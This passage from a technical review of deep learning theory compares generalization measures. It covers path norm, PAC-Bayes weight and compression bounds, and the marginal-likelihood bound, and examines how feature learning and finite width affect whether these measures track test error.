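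In the earlier network with one hidden unit and two weights equal to 1, changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 leaves the path norm the same, since 100 × 0.01 = 1. But multiplying both weights by 10 makes the path norm 100 times larger without changing any predicted label. The outputs also become 100 times larger, so researchers often divide the path norm by the margin, which is the amount by which the correct output exceeds the largest incorrect output.

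Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images. They used Adam and SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows | Path norm during a training run |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | Starts near 10^5 and falls steadily | Near 500, then declines slowly |
| Adam, 0.01 | Near 0.1, with both falls and rises | Climbs from about 0.01 to 1 |
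| Adam, 0.001 | Starts at 10^5 to 10^6 and falls by four orders of magnitude | Drops quickly, then rises moderately |

The test error hardly differed between the three settings. With SGD, the path norm fell faster than the error. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not solve the problem, because the ratio changed in much the same way.

Part of each downward slope comes from the division by m in the measure's definition. Between 100 and 50,000 examples, this division would reduce the measure by a factor of 22 even if the weights stayed the same. Where the curve for Adam rises, the sum over routes must be growing faster than the training set.

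Linear regression with more weights than examples is a simpler problem in which the optimiser can change the slope. Many solutions fit the data perfectly. The ℓ_r norm of a list of weights is (Σ|w|^r)^(1/r), and different training methods tend to find solutions with a small ℓ_p norm for different values of p. Zhang and Louis showed in separate work that, for p between 1 and 2, the ℓ_r norm of the chosen solution changes steadily in one direction as data are added if r is below 2(p − 1), and levels off if r is above it. With r = 1.5, the norm therefore keeps changing if training selects the solution for p = 2, but levels off if it selects the one for p = 1.5. They suggest that something similar happens in ResNet-50 but have not proved it.

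The last column of the table concerns drift within a single run. At the same learning rate, SGD reached zero training error after about 27 epochs and Adam after about 114. From then on, the path norm slowly fell under SGD and kept rising under Adam. Larger outputs still reduce the cross-entropy loss after the network classifies every training example correctly, so the weights can keep growing. Zhang and Louis think Adam amplifies this growth and SGD with momentum restrains it.

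### A steadier measure that misses the data

Zhang and Louis also tested a weight-space PAC-Bayes measure that many researchers consider one of the best of its kind:

√{[‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(m/δ) + 10]/m}.

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in the weights. The first term is half the divergence between a Gaussian centred on the trained weights and one centred on the origin. The measure changes less with the training settings than the path norm does, but it also hardly changes with the dataset. For ResNet-50 with fixed settings, the measure's learning curves for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 nearly coincide, although the test errors are far apart and fall at different rates.

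Corrupted labels give a similar result. Zhang and Louis trained networks on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images in two classes. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 as the share of wrong labels increased. With Adam at 0.001 it dipped slightly and then rose again, staying around 8, and with SGD at 0.01 it stayed between 12 and 13. Changing the optimiser therefore moved the measure further than corrupting the labels did. Under SGD, the path norm fell with corruption at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1, though a hundredfold change in the learning rate is large.

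The marginal-likelihood bound tracks both label corruption and the order of the datasets, and it also had roughly the right slopes. The comparison is slightly uneven because Zhang and Louis calculated the bound for two-class versions of the datasets.

The experiment with rearranged MNIST pixels applies all three measures to the same task. The next table shows the results for ResNet-50 trained on 10,000 images, using the version of each network with the best cross-entropy.

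| Pixels | Optimiser | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound | Path norm | Weight-space measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SGD | 2.2% | 10.1% | 2,980 | 15.4 |
| Original | Adam | 1.6% | 10.1% | 0.173 | 4.5 |
| Same rearrangement | SGD | 6.0% | 17.0% | 3,375 | 13.5 |
| Same rearrangement | Adam | 4.6% | 17.0% | 0.016 | 4.1 |
| Independent rearrangements | SGD | 46.0% | 50.4% | 117 | 13.8 |
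| Independent rearrangements | Adam | 43.7% | 50.4% | 0.081 | 4.2 |

Independent rearrangements destroy nearly all the useful information in the images, yet both post-training measures are lower in the last two rows than in the first two. For a fully connected network, however, both measures rise when this information is lost. With SGD, for example, the weight-space measure rises from 1.5 to 2.2.

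The weight-space values are also far too large to serve as bounds, since a value of 1 corresponds to a gap of 100% between training and test error. Solving the formula for the weight-space divergence gives about 405,000 nats for Adam on the original images and 4.7 million for SGD. The divergence between distributions over functions, ln(1/P(S)), is about 1,050 nats for the same images. Most of the weight-space divergence therefore depends on which weights the optimiser found, and the effect of changing the difficulty of the data is small by comparison.

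### Scoring instability

To compare more measures, Zhang and Louis defined a score called conditional measure spread. They take every pair of training runs whose test errors differ by no more than a fixed tolerance, calculate the absolute difference between the natural logs of the measure in the two runs, and report the median over all pairs. If the score is s, the measure typically differs by a factor of e^s between two runs with nearly the same error.

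The experiments used three convolutional architectures, two datasets (Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10), seven learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, two optimisers and two stopping rules, with eight random seeds for each combination. The table gives the median over the six pairs of dataset and architecture, with a tolerance of one percentage point.

| Measure | Score | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1 |
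| Weight-space PAC-Bayes, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.084 | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 |
| Weight-space PAC-Bayes, as defined above | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | 65.467 | 3 × 10^28 |

(A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input.)

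A second score separates the effect of the training settings from the effect of chance. It is the median for pairs of runs with different settings minus the median for pairs that differ only in their random seed. For the weight-space measure in the fourth row, this score is 0.638, so the settings cause much of the variation.

The last figure is so large partly because of how the measure is defined. Raising a measure to a power changes its score, although multiplying it by a constant does not. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR10, the product of spectral norms has a score of 53.8. Taking the 50th root of the product, since the network has about 50 layers, would lower the score to about 1.1 without changing how the measure ranks networks. The score is therefore better for comparing versions of one measure than for comparing measures built in different ways.

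It also ignores how much a measure changes when the error does change. The number of weights gets a perfect score because it is constant for each architecture, but Zhang and Louis point out that few people consider it a good measure of complexity for modern networks. The adjusted PAC-Bayes measure also does well, which is a reason not to dismiss all post-training measures.

### Growing the weights without changing the function

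Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard size. If such a layer follows every trainable layer, multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves every output unchanged. An optimiser can therefore produce weights of very different sizes that compute the same function.

When the weights are c times as large, a given change in a weight has 1/c times the effect, so the gradient is 1/c times as large. A step must be c times as long to make the same relative change in the weights, so the learning rate must be c² times as large.

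Zhang and Louis extend a 2019 result by Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora to prove an exact correspondence between two ways of training. The first run uses a constant learning rate η and constant weight decay. The second starts with a learning rate of ηg, multiplies it by g² at each step, and adjusts the weight decay to match. For g above 1 and within an allowed range, the weights in the second run after t steps are g^t times those in the first. The two networks therefore compute the same function at every step.

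With g = 1.001, the weights in the second run are about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 steps. If σ stays fixed, the weight-space measure grows by nearly the same factor. It can stay constant only if σ grows with the weights.

Zhang and Louis tested the effect on MNIST with a normalized, fully connected network and held its final layer fixed. As they increased g, the path norm and the weight-space PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, with and without weight decay, while the test error stayed close to 10%. Dividing by the margin cannot correct the path norm here, because the outputs do not grow with the weights.

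The result shows that weight size alone gives no information about the function such a network computes. P(S) avoids this problem because it depends only on the labels that random networks produce. The result does not prove that weight size is useless in ordinary runs, since training does not require an exponentially growing learning rate.

### Compression bounds

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) gives the tightest bounds in the audit. Its prior assigns higher probability to networks that can be described by shorter files. If the file is l bits long, the complexity term in the bound is at most about l ln 2 + 2 ln l.

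To get a short file, they start from random weights θ₀ and train only d numbers, collected in a list v:

θ = θ₀ + Av,

where A is a fixed random matrix. The full network may have millions of weights, but the file needs to store only v. They round each entry of v to one of L levels and use a code that gives common levels shorter descriptions. The file then takes at most about

d·H + L(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits,

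where H is the entropy of the levels in bits. For MNIST they used d = 1,000 and L = 7. Since H cannot exceed log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81, the file takes at most about 3,000 bits, or 0.37 kilobytes, close to the reported 0.38.

With all ten classes, the resulting error bounds are 11.6% for MNIST, 32.8% for Fashion-MNIST and 58.2% for CIFAR10. As with the marginal-likelihood bound, rearranging pixels worsened the bound for convolutional networks but not for fully connected ones, and random labels made the bound useless.

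Zhang and Louis separated the bound into its parts. They found that the compressed network's training error is large and grows with the training set until it is close to the test error, while the complexity term stays almost flat. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because it includes this large training error, which reflects the quality of the compression rather than how the original network generalizes.

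The published figures support the first criticism. The compressed CIFAR10 network takes up 1.2 kilobytes, or about 6,800 nats. For a network of that size and 50,000 training images, the standard square-root bound is about 26 percentage points above the training error. Lotfi and colleagues used a tighter formula and still got an error bound of 58.2%, so the compressed network must have mislabelled roughly a third of the training images. An ordinary network can fit all of them. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether a bound on the compressed network can be used to learn anything about the uncompressed one.

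The flat complexity term is weaker evidence, because Zhang and Louis kept d, the number of adjustable parameters, constant as they added data. It was 3,500 in one CIFAR10 experiment and 10,000 in another. The file length depends mainly on d, so it could hardly have grown. A network with 3,500 adjustable parameters also has to make more mistakes as the number of labels increases, which may explain the rising training error.

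Lotfi and colleagues instead choose d to minimise the bound and add a few bits to the file to record the choice. According to the supplement to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds*, the best values were 1,000 for MNIST, 2,500 for Fashion-MNIST, 3,500 for CIFAR10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100, with files of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 4.1 kilobytes. When d is free to vary, the complexity term does increase with the difficulty of the dataset. Choosing d again at each training set size would be a fairer test of whether the complexity term also varies with the amount of data.

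The supplement also reports a quantity closer to −ln P(S), the combined length of the file and the information needed to recover the labels from the network's predictions. The CIFAR10 labels take 20.3 kilobytes on their own and 8.6 with the best network. The networks that minimise this total are larger than those that minimise the error bound. Larger networks often generalise better in practice, so the total may be the better guide. Lotfi and colleagues list the bound's bias towards small networks as a limitation.

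A tight bound can also be misleading. When Lotfi and colleagues learned the prior from 80% of the CIFAR10 training data, the bound fell to 16.6%, but the best value of d was zero. This means the network learned nothing further from the remaining 20%, so there was no learning left to explain and the bound amounted to a test of the prior on held-out images.

Lotfi and colleagues compared SGD with full-batch training, which removes the randomness of small batches by using every example at each step. On MNIST, the best bounds were 11.55% with SGD and 11.20% with full batches. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, they were 74.7% and 75.3%. They infer that the biases of SGD may help but are not needed to explain why networks generalize. The gap was larger for a small convolutional network on CIFAR10, reported in the supplement, where the bound was 58.2% with SGD and at best 61.4% with full batches.

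### Should a measure react to the optimiser?

The marginal-likelihood bound would score zero for instability, as would the number of weights, because neither calculation involves the optimiser. This stability follows from the formula, so it is not evidence that the bound is accurate. Zhang and Louis accept that stability is necessary but not sufficient, and that the bound is stable largely because it ignores training settings.

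Its results on different datasets are better evidence, since nothing in the formula forces the bound to put MNIST below CIFAR10.

Many researchers think a good measure should depend on the optimiser. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that different optimisers find qualitatively different solutions, and that people can introduce inductive bias through the choice of optimiser, much as they do through the choice of architecture. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) gives an example, comparing SGD with a version of L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. SGD found solutions that generalised better and lay in flatter regions, with lower loss barriers between them. Peleg and Hein's experiments with the scale of the initial weights provide similar evidence.

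Zhang and Louis reply that they object only to measures that change when the predictions do not. If a new optimiser changes the predictions, a good measure should change with the test error. They try to separate the two cases by comparing networks at matched stages, such as the first epoch with perfect training accuracy, or by rescaling weights in ways that cannot change the function.

This standard is sensible, but the marginal-likelihood bound meets only part of it. The bound stays the same when the predictions do, but it also stays the same when they change. In the paper's own MNIST results for ResNet-50, choosing the most accurate version of each network gives a test error of 2.5% for SGD and 1.4% for Adam, while the bound is 10.1% for both. On the standard test set of 10,000 images, that is about 250 mistakes against 140, too large a gap to come from the choice of test images alone.

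The post-training measures do reflect this difference. For ResNet-50, SGD has the higher error in all three pixel conditions, and also the higher path norm and weight-space measure. This is weak evidence for these measures, because it is one comparison between two optimisers repeated on related tasks, and a path norm 17,000 times larger poorly reflects the size of a 1.4-fold increase in error. Still, either measure would have been more useful than P(S) for choosing between SGD and Adam for this network.

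Valle-Pérez and Louis had counted the bound's insensitivity to the optimiser as a failure. Zhang and Louis call it a virtue in a predictor and say that nobody should judge the bound by its ability to explain differences between optimisers. That is fair if the bound is only meant to relate architectures to data, but then its insensitivity cannot count as an advantage over measures designed for the harder task of explaining those differences.

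They also concede that the Gaussian-process calculation leaves out much of ordinary practice, such as data augmentation and feature learning, and they recommend repeating the audit where these omissions matter. If the bound stopped tracking the error but a post-training measure unaffected by rescaling still tracked it, they would count that in favour of the post-training measure.

Among existing quantities, P(f) for the function that training found comes closest to what they ask for in their reply, because it can change only when the function does. But it takes a lot of compute to estimate, and there is no tight bound.

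Viallard, Emonet and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*, bound the error of a network drawn with probability proportional to e^(−μ), where μ is any score the user chooses that depends on the weights and the training set. A norm or a flatness score can therefore appear in a valid bound. With a uniform prior over a bounded set of weights, the main term is the score of a network drawn from the prior minus the score of the network drawn from the e^(−μ) distribution, divided by m. But the theorem covers only draws from the e^(−μ) distribution, which Viallard and colleagues approximate by adding noise to gradient descent. Applying it to a network trained with ordinary SGD requires the same kind of extra assumption as applying the marginal-likelihood bound.

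## Tests where networks learn features

Feature learning is a change in a network's internal representation during training. For example, a network that classifies photographs may start with random filters and end with filters that respond to edges and textures. Estimates of the marginal-likelihood bound that use the Gaussian-process limit cannot account for this change, although Zhang and Louis note that it can be crucial to the learning curve on some datasets. This limitation comes from the estimate, since the theorem holds for networks of any width.

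### What infinite width removes

Consider a network with one hidden layer of N units, and let h_i(x) be the value of unit i on input x. If the hidden weights W stay fixed and only the output weights are random and Gaussian, the outputs are exactly jointly Gaussian, with a kernel that depends on W:

K_W(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ h_i(x) h_i(x′), summed over the N units.

The marginal likelihood of the whole network is therefore

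P(S) = the average over W of P(S | K_W),

where P(S | K_W) is the probability that a Gaussian process with kernel K_W fits the training set. In the posterior, the probability of each W is proportional to its prior probability times P(S | K_W). Hidden layers with useful features therefore become more common when one discards the networks that do not fit. This is feature learning by selection, without an optimiser.

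Suppose nearly all hidden layers give the training labels a probability of e^(−100), but a fraction e^(−20) have features that raise that probability to e^(−30). Then P(S) is about e^(−50), and almost every network in the posterior has the rare features.

In an infinitely wide network, K_W is an average over infinitely many units, so it is the same for every W, and selecting among weights cannot change it. The architecture and the weight distribution determine the kernel independently of the labels. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) concluded that infinite Bayesian networks cannot learn representations.

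At finite width, the probability that N random units together depart from their average typically shrinks exponentially with N, while the benefit of better features grows with the number of labels. As a rule of thumb, selection for better features matters once the training set is at least about as large as the width. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) uses large-deviations theory, the mathematics of such exponentially rare events, to recover feature learning in wide Bayesian networks.

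A published estimate of P(S) can miss what a trained network learns for reasons besides infinite width. An optimiser may find features that are rare even in the posterior of a finite network. Practitioners also often start from weights pretrained on other data, or augment the images with flipped and cropped copies, whereas the estimates assume random initial weights and the original images.

These omissions need different remedies. The theorem holds for any prior fixed in advance, so one could use the P(S) of a finite network, which would reflect the features that posterior sampling learns. Pretrained weights with random noise added would also define a valid prior if the pretraining data are independent of the training set. But no choice of prior makes P(S) reflect features that only the optimiser finds.

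Augmentation is harder to account for. Copies of an image are not independent examples, so m remains the number of originals. If a learner draws only from networks that label both the originals and the copies correctly, the proof still works with P(S) replaced by the probability of fitting all of them. That probability is smaller, so the bound rises even when augmentation lowers the error. A prior that favours functions unaffected by flips and crops would avoid this increase.

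### A parity of three bits

Suppose each input is 40 random bits and the label is the parity of three of them. There are 40 × 39 × 38/6 = 9,880 such targets. A uniform prior over them gives the training labels a probability of at least 1/9,880, so ln(1/P(S)) is at most 9.2 nats, however many examples there are. Each wrong parity has a 50% chance of matching any one label, so after 20 examples the expected number of wrong parities that still fit is 9,879/2^20, or about 0.01.

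A fixed kernel needs far more data. As with the rearranged MNIST pixels, reordering every input's bits in the same way leaves the kernel of a fully connected network unchanged, so the kernel treats all 9,880 targets alike. With labels coded as −1 and 1, its prediction after m examples is a weighted sum of the functions k(x, x_1), …, k(x, x_m). The space spanned by these functions has at most m dimensions and does not depend on the labels.

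The 9,880 parities are uncorrelated, so in the space of functions they point in perpendicular directions, each with length 1. The squared lengths of their projections onto a space of m dimensions add up to at most m. By symmetry, every parity has the same expected share, which is at most m/9,880. With 1,000 examples, the kernel's prediction can therefore account for about 10% of the target's variance at best, and it needs on the order of 9,880 examples to learn the target. (This limits squared error. A function can have the right signs and still fit poorly in that sense, so the limit on classification error is not strict.)

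Symmetry alone does not cause this failure. A prior that chooses one of the 9,880 parities or its opposite at random treats the bits alike, and so does a Gaussian process that adds up all the parities with independent Gaussian coefficients of equal variance. The two also have the same kernel. Under the first prior, the negative log probability of 1,000 parity labels is at most 9.9 nats. Under the Gaussian process, it is roughly estimated at 670 nats, only slightly below the 693 for coin flipping, because a random mixture of thousands of parities almost never resembles a single one.

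A finite network can do better than the Gaussian process. Take 100 hidden ReLUs, code the bits as 0 and 1, and let every weight and bias be one of the nine whole numbers from −4 to 4, with equal probability. If s is the number of 1s among the three relevant bits, the output

−1 + 2·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 1) + 4·ReLU(s − 2)

is 1 when s is odd and −1 when it is even. To produce it, three hidden units must have exactly the right 123 weights and biases, and the output layer must have the right 101, including a weight of zero for each of the other 97 units. So P(S) is at least 9^(−224), and ln(1/P(S)) is at most 492 nats for any number of examples.

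| Prior | ln(1/P(S)) for 1,000 examples | Upper limit on ε |
|---|---|---|
| One parity or its opposite, chosen at random | At most 9.9 | 2.6% |
| Network with 100 hidden units | At most 492 | 40% |
| Gaussian process with the same kernel as the first prior | About 670 | About 50% |

*All rows: δ = γ = 0.01.*

For the finite network, the limit falls to 9.7% with 5,000 examples and 5.0% with 10,000. The true values may be much lower, because the count includes only one way of computing the target, as does the count by Buzaglo and colleagues for narrow teachers. Each additional hidden unit adds 2.2 nats to the upper limit on the negative log marginal likelihood, so the guarantee weakens as the network approaches infinite width.

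### How gradient training finds the bits

Guess and Check could take up to e^492 attempts to find the parity network, whereas gradient training can use partial progress. With bits coded as −1 and 1, the gradient for a hidden unit's weight on one bit depends on how well the unit's activity correlates with the product of that bit and the label. This product is the parity of the other two relevant bits if the bit is relevant, and a parity of four bits if it is irrelevant. A random unit usually correlates more weakly with the four-bit parity.

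The weights on the relevant bits therefore tend to receive slightly larger gradient updates. As these weights grow, the unit depends more on those bits, and the updates get larger. Eventually the hidden layer reduces the problem to one with only three bits, which the output layer can solve easily.

The initial push has to stand out from the noise of a finite training set, which explains why gradient training needs far more than 20 examples. The push also weakens quickly as the number of relevant bits increases. Specifying a parity of 20 bits out of 40 takes only 25.6 nats, but ordinary gradient training cannot learn it. P(S) does not measure how hard a function is to find, so it would not indicate this failure even if it were calculated from an ideal prior.

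Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, measured how much data a network needs to discover such features. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on several tasks, each of which was to compute the parity of 3 bits out of 32. Extra input bits indicated which task to solve. The target for each task was one of 4,960 possible 3-bit parities, and the network learned a task after about 800 examples of it.

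In Nam and colleagues' simplified model, the learned share of a task after d examples is 1 − √(1 − d/800), which is 29% after 400 examples, 50% after 600 and 100% after 800. They calibrated the model on a network with one task, and it predicted when a network with five tasks would learn each one, although real networks improve more abruptly than the model does. When they built the parity functions into the model, it learned a task from a single example, so nearly all of the 800 examples go towards finding the feature.

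They did not train a kernel for comparison. By the argument above, a kernel that treats the 32 bits alike could account for at most 16% of the target's variance after 800 examples.

A marginal likelihood based on a suitable prior could still track this kind of learning. Nam and colleagues consider a long list of parity tasks in which the frequency of the k-th most common task is proportional to, for example, k^(−1.6). With m training examples, their model's loss then falls as m^(−0.375), and the training set contains on the order of m^0.625 different tasks. If the prior assigns a reasonable probability to each parity, each new task adds a few nats to the negative log marginal likelihood. Dividing the total by m gives m^(−0.375), the same exponent as the loss.

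### Finite and infinite networks on images

Classifying photographs is a less extreme test than learning parities, and fixed kernels can do it fairly well. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with their infinite-width counterparts on all ten classes of CIFAR10. The table shows test accuracy for fully connected networks with 2,048 units per layer and convolutional networks with 512 channels per layer.

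| Architecture | One trained network | Average of 64 trained networks | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 58.1% | 58.6% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Convolutional, average pooling | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.0% |

Lee and colleagues used the mean of the Gaussian process's posterior, which averages out the differences between draws, so it is fairer to compare it with the average of 64 trained networks. That average was barely better than the fixed kernel for the first two architectures, but about six points better for the third. The marginal-likelihood bound, however, applies to single draws.

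These networks had a small learning rate and no weight decay, which keeps training close to the infinite-width limit. Weight decay and early stopping raised accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9%, well above the Gaussian process's, in a differently scaled version of the convolutional network without pooling. But early stopping allowed this network to misclassify some training examples, and the marginal-likelihood theorem does not cover networks that do.

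Augmentation also helped the trained networks more than it helped the Gaussian process. Augmentation, weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping together raised the fully connected network's accuracy to 67.4%. The Gaussian process reached 62.4% with augmentation and an extra preprocessing step.

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image. Without pooling, this weight sharing has no effect on the outputs in the infinite-width limit, so a network with separate filters at each position has the same kernel and the same estimated P(S). Lee and colleagues found that a fairly narrow shared-filter network trained with weight decay tolerated shifted images much better than a wide one did, so weight sharing can matter at finite width.

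The most direct evidence on learning curves comes from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the idealized model of gradient descent that predicted SGD less well than the posterior did in Mingard and colleagues' experiments. The NTK differs from the kernel used to estimate P(S), but both are fixed in advance, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the infinite-width Bayesian network as analogous to the "lazy" limit of training, in which features hardly change.

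Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large collection of computer-generated images. The network's error fell as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.307, compared with 0.213 for the infinite-width NTK. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network and 26 times for the kernel.

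The difference persisted across many settings. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Changing the learning rate gave exponents from 0.262 to 0.333. Full-batch training gave 0.294, so the noise of small batches is not the main cause. Vyas and colleagues attribute the advantage to feature learning at finite width, but they did not sample from the posterior of a finite network, so their results cannot show whether posterior sampling would learn the same features.

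They also found that, with 4,000 training examples, the network's error first fell as the width increased and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. On a second task, with 1,000 examples and up to 4,096 channels, the rise was more pronounced. The infinite-width estimate of P(S) cannot reproduce this pattern.

If the kernel behind P(S) had the same disadvantage as the NTK, the ratio of the bound to the network's error would grow like m^0.094. Ten times as much data would increase the ratio by only 24%, which would be hard to notice in the image experiments of Valle-Pérez and Louis, especially as expectation propagation adds its own systematic error. A thousand times as much data would nearly double the ratio.

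Vyas and colleagues also tested a simple kind of pretraining, in which they trained the network on part of the data, extracted its NTK, and used that kernel to learn from further examples. The kernel improved when the network was trained on more data. But a kernel taken after a fixed number of examples still had a worse exponent than the network, which can keep changing its features as data arrive. A prior based on pretrained weights might have the same weakness if its estimate of P(S) relied on a fixed kernel. The pretraining used the same small task, so the result is weak evidence about models pretrained on much larger and more varied data.

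### More feature learning, better generalization?

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, distinguish the strength of feature learning, meaning how much the network's representation changes, from its usefulness. They measure usefulness by the feature-learning gap, the error of the network's NTK minus the error of the trained network. The group includes Louis, who helped develop the marginal-likelihood bound, and Mingard, who compared SGD with posterior sampling.

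The gap is very large for staircase functions. The function tested takes 30 bits, coded as −1 and 1, and adds up eight products of them. These include z_7, z_2z_7 and z_0z_2z_7, so a network that has found one bit can use it to find the next. With about 1,000 examples or more, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's. In another experiment, with 20,000 examples, the network's test loss was 2 × 10^(−7).

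The longest product in the sum contains seven bits, and there are 2,035,800 possible products of seven bits. By the same argument as for the parity of three bits, a kernel that treats the bits alike can account for at most 1% of that term's variance after 20,000 examples. The kernel's squared error therefore stays at about 1 or more.

On CIFAR10, a residual network's error fell at roughly the same rate as its NTK's until about 10,000 examples. Göring and colleagues could predict the contrast between the tasks from the alignment of kernel and target, meaning how much of the target lies in the directions the kernel learns fastest. This alignment is high for the image labels and low for the staircase function. The high alignment on images would also explain why P(S) predicts so well there even though its kernel never changes.

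Göring and colleagues tested the strength measures by training networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. One measure compares the NTK before and after training. On CIFAR10, it did not distinguish true from shuffled labels. On the staircase function, it rose more for the true labels with about 3,000 or more examples, but this difference disappeared when they rescaled the network's output. The rescaling hardly affected the network's error. Another measure, which counts how many of the last hidden layer's features make up most of the learned function, also failed to separate true from shuffled labels.

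These results refute the claim that stronger feature learning implies better generalization. Features can still be important, since the staircase function is nearly impossible to learn without them. A network that memorizes shuffled labels also has to change its representation, so the similar amount of change is not surprising.

One version of the last-layer measure did track the error closely. It measures how well the learned features describe the true function, rather than the function the network has learned, so using it requires knowing the true function in advance.

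P(S) has the opposite weakness. It separates true from shuffled labels on images, but with a fixed kernel it would greatly overestimate the error on a two-class version of the staircase problem. So a high bound can mean either that the task is hard for the network or that the network needs features the kernel lacks.

### Marginal likelihood at finite width

For deep linear networks, theorists can calculate the marginal likelihood exactly at any width. These networks have several layers of weights but no nonlinear units, so the output is f(x) = θ·x, where the list of numbers θ comes from multiplying the layers' weight matrices. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, derived a formula for any training set with no more examples than input dimensions, for networks with one output. The posterior depends mainly on an effective depth,

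number of hidden layers × number of examples / width.

With 5 hidden layers and 1,000 training examples, a network has an effective depth of 5 if its width is 1,000, but only 0.05 if its width is 100,000. For wide networks, the marginal likelihood grows with effective depth. When the width is proportional to the size of the training set, the marginal likelihood is highest if the depth is also proportional to the width, and it is exponentially smaller for much shallower networks.

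However, this marginal likelihood is a density for exact numerical outputs, not P(S). Hanin and Zlokapa note that the prior over θ is the same in every direction. The signs of the outputs, which determine the class labels, depend only on the direction of θ, so P(S) is the same for every depth and width. All the differences they calculate come from the length of θ.

The same distinction applies to nonlinear networks. *Lecture notes* (2026) describes two approaches to feature learning in Bayesian networks, one in which the data rescale the infinite-width kernel and another in which the kernel adapts to the data. Multiplying the whole kernel by a constant doesn't change the signs of the outputs, so only a change in the kernel's shape can affect P(S).

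*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier theory predicts a pure rescaling for fully connected networks with one hidden layer and one output, if width and training set size grow in proportion. This would fit Peleg and Hein's finding that P(S) hardly changed with width, although they used at most 32 examples. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) likewise describes feature learning in this regime as limited, but says more is possible when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. The parity network above meets that condition with a training set of 5,000 examples, since it has 4,201 weights and biases.

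Some theories of infinitely wide networks use very small initial outputs, so the hidden layers have to change substantially to reach targets of −1 and 1. But shrinking the outputs does not change their signs, so P(S) stays the same here too. The network has to learn features because its outputs must reach a certain size, which is a stricter requirement than correct labels. A learner that samples under this requirement departs further from the prior, so its PAC-Bayes bound is higher, even if its error is lower.

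Theories that let the kernel's shape adapt usually track an m × m matrix for every layer and solve for all of them together, which Baglioni and colleagues describe as numerically difficult. Their approximation replaces these matrices with at most one number per layer for fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, it allows more complex changes to the kernel, which could alter P(S). They found that its predictions generally agreed well with samples from the posteriors of finite networks, with up to about ten layers and about 1,000 examples, but were less accurate when depth and training set were both large. The tests used squared error, so they do not directly measure how well the approximation would estimate P(S).

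Baglioni and colleagues also cite earlier work for the view that the biases of training algorithms change performance quantitatively but not qualitatively. If so, a finite-width posterior would capture most of what trained networks learn. But on very small training sets, Peleg and Hein found differences that seem more than minor. For example, greater width helped networks trained with SGD but not randomly sampled ones.

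One could also estimate P(S) for a finite network by drawing many hidden layers and averaging P(S | K_W). But rare cases can dominate the average, as with the local volumes that Scherlis and Belrose estimated. In the example with a share of e^(−20), useful features appear about once in 500 million draws. A much smaller sample would almost certainly miss them and give an estimate near e^(−100), the value for a network that learns no features, instead of e^(−50).
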